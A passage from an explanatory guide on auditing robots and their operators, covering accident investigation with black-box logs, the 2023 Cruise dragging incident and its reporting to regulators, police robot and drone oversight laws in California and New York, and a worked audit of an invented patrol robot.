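| The robot hits the woman | Robot | 17:40:13 | 17:40:13 |

The worker answered three seconds after the woman crouched, while looking at an image that was seven seconds old. An auditor who corrected only the camera's timestamps would mistakenly think that the worker had answered one second before she crouched.

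Engineers then replay the recorded inputs through the same version of the software. The robot stays still when they remove the worker's answer. It also stays still when they keep the answer but replace the crouching woman with a standing one, because the software detects her. The accident therefore depended on both an outdated image and software that missed a crouching person. The brakes were not a cause, since the motor record shows that the wheels stopped within a fifth of a second of the stop command.

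The interviews may reveal causes that no machine recorded. The auditor should interview people before showing them the video or the timeline, which could change what they remember. The worker might say that images often freeze, or that managers expect an answer within ten seconds. *Robot Accident Investigation* advises investigators to corroborate witness accounts, which can be unreliable, so the auditor would check both claims against the desk's other records.

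Without these interviews, the company might blame the worker and close the case. *Robot Accident Investigation* cites research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for failures they only partly controlled. The worker's answer was a cause of this accident, but the company chose to show a still image without saying how old it was. Another worker would probably have made the same mistake. The remedy is to send live video or reject answers based on old images, and to retrain the software to detect crouching people.

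People speak less freely to someone who can punish them. In aviation, safety investigators work separately from anyone who assigns blame or liability. A permit office that also issues fines cannot offer the same protection. A town should therefore appoint a separate investigator for serious incidents and decide beforehand how the office may use the interviews.

### Rehearse with a staged accident

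*Robot Accident Investigation* uses a fictional case to show what a black box can add to witness accounts. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen, and a neighbour finds her on the floor. Her care robot should have raised the alarm but didn't. Rose remembers reaching for a high cupboard and slipping. A paramedic noticed the robot moving about aimlessly, and the neighbour did not notice it. None of them can explain why it failed to call for help.

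The black box shows that the robot had been losing its connection to the flat's central hub on and off for 24 hours, including at the time of the fall. Its cameras and other sensors were producing faulty data. The robot had also asked aloud for help with the connection several times, but Rose apparently didn't understand the problem. The black box could not show why the sensor data was faulty, but the cleaner said in her interview that she wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, which had almost certainly damaged the sensors.

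The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. They recommend adding a backup connection and sending fault alerts to an engineer instead of Rose. Because the case is invented, the recorder holds all the data they need. A real recorder might have overwritten the relevant hours or never recorded the connection.

RoboTIPS, the British research project behind this framework, then staged accidents with real robots. In July 2022, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, five volunteers with no professional acting experience acted out an accident involving Pepper, a humanoid robot with a black box and pre-programmed behaviour. Two investigators examined the staged accident. In the later exoskeleton exercise, Winfield and colleagues used volunteers as investigators too.

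The organisers of a mock accident know what happened, so they can tell whether the investigators got it right. The exercise is a weaker guide to how people behave after a real injury, when the company faces a lawsuit and a worker may lose a job. A town could still stage a mock accident cheaply with a robot, a dummy and a few volunteers. If the company takes two weeks to find the logs during the exercise, or sends them without a key to the codes, the town can fix the problem before anyone gets hurt.

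### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved off and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side collision. The car then tried to pull over out of traffic, as it was programmed to do after a side collision, and reached 7.7 miles an hour (12 km/h) with the woman underneath. A side camera filmed her legs, but the software did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive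 human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

The next day, Cruise's staff met officials from the city, NHTSA and the DMV. In its order of 24 October, the DMV wrote that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise had not disclosed any further movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the longer footage on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV the whole video.

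Quinn Emanuel's report partly supported the company. It found that staff had tried to play the full video in their meetings with regulators, but that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly or completely. Staff had intended the video to show the dragging, so they did not mention it, although more than 100 employees knew about it before those meetings. Managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the initial impact. The lawyers criticised the company's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but they did not find that its leaders had set out to deceive anyone.

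Cruise paid for that report, so its conclusion about intent deserves some caution. The DMV also had a reason to prefer its own version, since overlooking the dragging in a video it had been shown would have been embarrassing. Both accounts agree on the most important point, that nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging at the meeting.

A poor internet connection also cannot explain why Cruise's written crash reports left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

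The DMV ordered the immediate suspension of Cruise's permits for public service and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The committee's paper correctly calls this a suspension in one passage but mistakenly calls it a revocation in another. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and its robotaxi service did not return. Under the 2026 rules for cars in service, the DMV can still suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information.

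What officials learn from a company's presentation depends on the length of the clip, the quality of the connection and what the presenter chooses to mention. They need the logs and the original files from every camera, covering the whole period from before the first contact until somebody switched the car off. They should also ask in writing for a list of every movement the car made after the first contact. A signed answer that leaves out a movement is much stronger evidence of misrepresentation than conflicting memories of a meeting.

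A city could have spotted the gap in this video from its own evidence. If the fire crew's photographs show the car 20 feet beyond its position in the last frame, the video is missing something. That distance is about one and a half times the length of the Chevrolet Bolt that Cruise used. Under the testing rules, a credible report from a local agency is now enough for the California DMV to demand information about an incident, including video, the software version and all incidents of the same type.

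The state requires cars to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep it for three years, but the rules set no minimum for the time after the collision. A recorder that met only this requirement could have captured the first impact and missed the dragging.

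## Audit robots run by the police and city departments

A police department that runs its own robots may not need a permit from anyone, unlike Cruise, which had to satisfy a regulator that could revoke its permits. The officials who ask for the department's logs often work for the same government.

When the police or a city department runs a robot, the council can refuse the money for it, set conditions before anyone buys it, and read the contracts and invoices. But the council's usual penalties work badly, because a fine on the police only moves public money between accounts. The police can also withhold records on the ground that they are part of criminal investigations, which a delivery company can rarely do.

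Product rules may not help either, because the European Union's Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". The maker of a purpose-built police robot therefore does not have to meet Annex III's requirements for records of software changes and safety decisions. The exclusion depends on the robot's design, so an ordinary industrial robot should still be covered when a police force buys it. A European city buying a purpose-built robot can copy the record-keeping requirements into the purchase contract.

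### Which local laws reach the logs

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021) regulates police robots as military equipment. The San Francisco Police Department lists the law's first category as "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles", which covers drones and bomb-disposal robots whether or not an army has ever used them. It is less clear whether the category covers a robot that patrols a programmed route by itself, because there may be no one piloting it. The legislature changed the definition of military equipment in 2024, according to LAPD's *Assembly Bill 481*, so a council should check the current wording.

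Local police need their governing body's approval for a written use policy and must then report every year. State agencies must write a policy but don't need approval or have to report, as the California Department of Justice's *Guidance re* (2024) explains. The policy must cover costs, training, the rules for each authorised use and how the agency will ensure compliance, according to LegalFina's *Section § 7070*. The annual report summarises how the agency used each type of equipment, and the agency must put it online, under Public.Law's *Government Code section 7072*. The report also lists how many of each type the agency has and how many more it wants. The agency must then hold a public meeting about the report within 30 days, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*.

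None of these duties requires the police to hand over a log. An entry such as "ground robot, 34 patrols" might count as a summary of use, but it would not show where the robot went. The council can fix this when it votes on the policy by including an outside auditor's access to the logs among the policy's compliance measures.

Surveillance ordinances apply to equipment that collects data about people. New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy at least 90 days before they use a new technology, and gives the public 45 days to comment. An improvement to existing technology needs only an addendum, with no comment period. San Francisco's 2019 law applies to city departments generally, so unlike AB 481, it could cover a public works department's inspection robot that carries a camera.

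| Instrument | What the overseer gets | Does it reach raw logs? |
|---|---|---|
| AB 481 | Use policy, yearly summary, numbers of robots | Only if the council makes access a condition |
| San Francisco's surveillance law | Yearly disclosure of uses | Not through the disclosure |
| New York's POST Act | Published policy, yearly audit by the city's Department of Investigation | The public sees the policy; the auditors can request logs |
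| Civilian complaint board | Records about a complaint | Sometimes, for one encounter, depending on the board's powers |
| Inspector general | Records it requests for a review | In principle, but the police may not supply them |

Another weakness of San Francisco's law, according to the Controller's Office's *Audit Finds 2019 City Law on Surveillance Technology Needs to Be Revised*, is that it treats all surveillance technologies alike, whatever their risk. The city may therefore waste effort on low-risk tools instead of focusing on riskier ones, such as drones. A risk-based law might require only an inventory entry for a sewer-inspection robot, but monthly logs from the operator of a patrol robot. Departments would then have a reason to call their robots low-risk, so someone outside the department should assign the category.

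### San Francisco's votes on lethal force

AB 481 required San Francisco to decide publicly what its police could use robots for. The police had a dozen working ground robots, acquired between 2010 and 2017 to examine bombs and see into dark or smoky places. The department had never used one to deliver an explosive. It asked for permission to do so against violent suspects when lives were at stake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco supervisors vote to allow police to deploy robots that kill*.

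On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted eight to three to let police use robots to kill. Officers would first have to try other force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not subdue the suspect, and only a few high-ranking officers could authorise a robot to kill. The police argued that they would use the power only in extreme circumstances, to save innocent lives. In 2016, Dallas police had used a robot carrying explosives to kill a sniper who had shot dead five officers. Opponents feared that the policy would make the police more militarised and do most harm in poor and minority neighbourhoods. The Public Defender's office wanted to ban the use of robots to apply force against anyone.

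A week later, on 6 December, the supervisors reversed themselves after public protests. They barred the police from using robots for lethal force and sent the question back to a committee.

The ban is easier to audit than the conditions would have been, because any lethal use is a breach. Under the conditions, an auditor could have used logs and radio recordings to establish who authorised the use of a robot and what officers had already tried, but not whether they were right to conclude that nothing else would work. But the ban did not alter the robots, and a machine that can carry a camera to a suspect could probably carry an explosive charge, so an auditor would also check the inventory of explosives and attachments, and who can sign them out.

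### New York's reviews of robots and drones

The inspector general for New York City's police department (NYPD) works within the Department of Investigation, the city's anti-corruption agency. The inspector general's office reviewed two police robots in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024).

One was the Knightscope K5, a 398-pound (181 kg) wheeled robot that patrolled the Times Square subway station between midnight and 6 a.m. The trial ran from 22 September 2023 to February 2024. The inspector general asked for records of the trial, including its outcome, and received only a deployment plan dated 6 October, two weeks after the patrols began. Without more records, the office could not determine whether the police had followed their own policies.

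It still found problems by comparing documents. The published policy required officers to request each use of this type of camera and get a supervisor's approval, but the deployment plan allowed the K5 to repeat its route every night once the Chief of Transit had approved it. The policy also stated that the K5 had no known safety issues, although a K5 had run over a 16-month-old child in a shopping centre in 2016.

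The documents also left unclear whether the K5 recorded audio. Mayor Eric Adams had announced that it would not, but the policy described keeping its "video and acoustic data" for 30 days, and the inspector general judged that part of the policy accurate. An auditor could have settled the question by playing a few of the stored files.

The other robot was Digidog, the police name for Spot, a four-legged machine made by Boston Dynamics. Purchase records showed that the two Digidogs bought in 2023 had robotic arms and thermal cameras, and that the police also bought a gas detector and a laser scanner for making 3D maps. The published policy disclosed none of these features for Digidog. The manufacturer's instructions warn against use in homes, yet the police acknowledged using a Digidog inside one in July 2023. The police unit's internal guide banned putting weapons on the robot, but the published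 policy left this out, so the public could not hold the department to the ban.

The police had covered Digidog under a general policy on cameras, arguing that the POST Act does not require a separate policy for every type of hardware. The New York City Department of Investigation had objected to such grouping in its first review, in 2022, and the police rejected 14 of that review's 15 recommendations. The police have a point, since a separate policy for every new camera would make the important ones hard to find. The inspector general accepts grouping when technologies are substantially similar and the policy names each of them. Digidog does not meet the first condition, because it can open doors as well as record video.

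The office then reviewed police drone use in the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024). On 21 May 2024 it requested the deployment records for every police drone operation since the programme began. It received partial records on 13 December, five days before the review came out, and these included deployment records only for the Transit Bureau. The office again could not assess whether the police had followed their policy. The police normally keep drone video for 30 days, so footage from the day of the request would ordinarily have expired about six months before the office received any records.

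The missing records covered a police drone programme that grew from 119 deployments in 2019 to 2,871 in the first nine months of 2024. The review gives a total of 3,810 deployments since 2019, but the categories in its table add up to 3,843, partly because the 2023 total omits 24 training and testing deployments.

The partial records include 43 requests from the Transit Bureau for special flight permission but 44 approvals. One request may have produced two approvals, or a request may be missing from the records.

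The inspector general also found that several police units flew drones, although the policy allowed only one unit to. Some drones could fly without a pilot's control, lock a camera onto a person or break a window, and the policy disclosed none of these capabilities. The office found no records of the police using the autonomous features, but the department planned to fly drones autonomously to emergency calls.

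In March 2025 the NYPD (2025) accepted all ten of the review's recommendations. They all concerned the wording of the policy, so the police could carry them out without producing the missing flight records. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) reports that the police have fully implemented 159 of the office's 275 recommendations since 2015 and rejected 47, but these totals also do not measure access to evidence. The city charter requires the office to count the times the police withheld information. However, the count covers only closed investigations and those open for more than three years, so a refusal in an investigation still open after two years would not appear.

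The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that police pressure has weakened the office by restricting its access to records, preventing interviews and blacking out too much of key documents. The office still had no permanent head in May 2026. Sussman (2026) reports in *Mayor Mamdani Is Not Doing Enough on NYPD Oversight* that the Department of Investigation said it had felt it needed to wait for its own new commissioner.

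A council could reduce this dependence on cooperation. New York's police now enter flight details in a central database, and a read-only account would let the inspector general search it without waiting for a reply. The council could also set a deadline for handing over other records and suspend non-emergency use of a robot if the police miss that deadline.

### Public access to police video in Chula Vista

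Members of the public have less access than an inspector general. The police in Chula Vista, California, send drones ahead of officers to some emergency calls. In 2021 Art Castañares, a newspaper publisher, asked the department for a month of drone video. He wanted to check its assurances that it did not use the drones to spy on residents, KPBS (2023) reported. The department refused, and Castañares sued.

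The California Court of Appeal's *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023) sets out the police arguments for confidentiality. A police captain declared that officers initially treat every call as a possible crime. The state Supreme Court had warned in an earlier case that releasing investigation records could alert suspects, discourage witnesses and lead to the destruction of evidence. Drones also film private gardens on their way to a call. The city had almost 92 hours of video from about 370 calls and estimated that each hour would take 20 hours to redact, for a total of 1,833 hours, or 229 working days.

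The trial court accepted these arguments, but the appeal court rejected a blanket exemption and divided the video into three categories:

- Video in an investigation file is exempt.
- Video of a suspected crime is exempt even if the police never opened a file.
- Video from a factual inquiry, such as a call about a mountain lion or a water leak, does not qualify for the investigation exemption. The city can still withhold it by showing that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in release.

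The court sent the case back so that the city could sort its video, which it could do from call logs and flight reports without watching all of it. Sorting could greatly reduce the redaction work. Castañares had named four calls that he thought were not investigations. If only those four fell into the last category and were of average length, the city would have about one hour of video, which would take 20 hours to redact.

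The sorting also depends on how the police describe each call. The court noticed that some flight reports used the word "arson" and others "fire", with no explanation. An auditor should compare these labels with what the caller reported, since the choice of word could determine whether the public may see the video.

California's Supreme Court declined to review the decision in April 2024, according to Best Best & Krieger's *California Supreme Court Denies Petition for Review in Police Drone Footage Case*. Police departments therefore have to assess footage case by case (McNabb, 2025, *California Supreme Court Declines to Review Drone Footage Disclosure Case*).

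Police may have a weaker claim to the investigation exemption for video from a robot on a fixed patrol. The appeal court contrasted Chula Vista's drones, which an officer chooses to send to a particular call, with automatic number-plate readers, which scan every passing car. The state's Supreme Court had held that those scans are not investigation records, because the police do not aim them at a particular crime. A robot that films everyone in a station all night is more like the plate readers. The police could still argue that privacy outweighs the public interest in releasing its video.

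These rules govern only release to the public, not what an official auditor may see. An auditor bound to secrecy would not need the redactions and could watch all 92 hours of video in about 12 eight-hour days. Limited-access arrangements like those for company records would protect the investigations and the people in the video.

### The Policing Project's recommendations

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, has proposed ten rules for police robots. Lawmakers, not police departments, would decide what the robots may be used for, what data they may collect and how long the police may keep it. Departments would record the purpose, incident, data and outcome of every deployment. Inspectors general or similar officials would carry out routine audits.

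The most useful rule for an auditor would require people to decide where a robot patrols and how it interacts with the public, and would require the system to log their commands automatically. The robot could still steer around obstacles by itself. Logging should be automatic because an officer who sends a robot somewhere improper is unlikely to record it. The log should identify the person as well as the account, or officers who share a password will be impossible to tell apart.

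The Policing Project would generally require the police to announce in advance where robots will patrol and why. This would help the public notice if robots patrolled only certain neighbourhoods or appeared at protests. The police could object that offenders would go elsewhere. The proposal allows exceptions if a department documents significant reasons for secrecy.

Under the proposal, manufacturers would have to support their safety claims with data and be able to disable robots that a department uses unlawfully. A remote off switch gives a council a remedy that does not depend on the police, but a hacker might also use it, and a mistaken shutdown during a rescue could lead to deaths. A city could limit these risks by requiring a judge's order or two officials' approval before the manufacturer disables a robot. The proposal also calls for enforcement, either through lawsuits by people harmed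 by a violation or through an independent body that can provide a remedy.

### Audit one patrol robot

Suppose the police in the invented town lease a robot to patrol the bus station from midnight to 6 a.m. Officers may also send it to calls inside the station. The council has barred them from using it to film demonstrations or recognise faces. The auditor asks for a month of records.

| Record | Compare it with | What a mismatch could mean |
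|---|---|---|
| Approved uses | Purchase records, attachments, installed software | The robot has abilities the council never approved |
| Dispatch records | The robot's movement log | The robot made trips that nobody recorded |
| Operator commands | Reason for dispatch, staff rota | Someone diverted the robot or used a colleague's account |
| Video access | Case files, rules on sharing | Someone watched or copied video without a valid reason |
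| Complaints | All the other records for that time and place | The police misclassified or overlooked an event |

The dispatch records list 34 trips (30 night patrols and four calls), but the movement log shows the robot leaving its charging dock 37 times. According to maintenance records, two of the three extra trips were short tests after a wheel repair. Neither set of records explains the third, which lasted 50 minutes on a Saturday afternoon, during a demonstration outside the station.

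The command log shows that an operator stopped the robot at the entrance and pointed its camera at the crowd for 40 minutes. The next morning an officer copied 12 minutes of the video and entered a case number, but the police did not open that case until two days later. A demonstrator had complained about the robot that weekend.

Together, these records are strong evidence that the police broke the ban on filming demonstrations. The sergeant might say that somebody phoned in a threat and that nobody told the dispatcher in the rush. The auditor can check the phone records and read the case file in confidence. If the threat was real, the council may judge the trip less harshly, but the police still failed to record it. An annual summary based on the dispatch records would have reported 34 trips and left out the demonstration.

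The police hold all these records except perhaps the complaint, so the town needs the same safeguards as with a private operator, including log fingerprints deposited with the town clerk.

The auditor still has to find out where the 12 minutes of video went. New York's drone policy bars the police from putting facial recognition on a drone but allows them to run still images from its video through a separate face-matching system. If the town's officers did this with the robot's video, the robot's software would pass inspection, and only the export record and the face-matching system's log would show that the police had identified people in the crowd.
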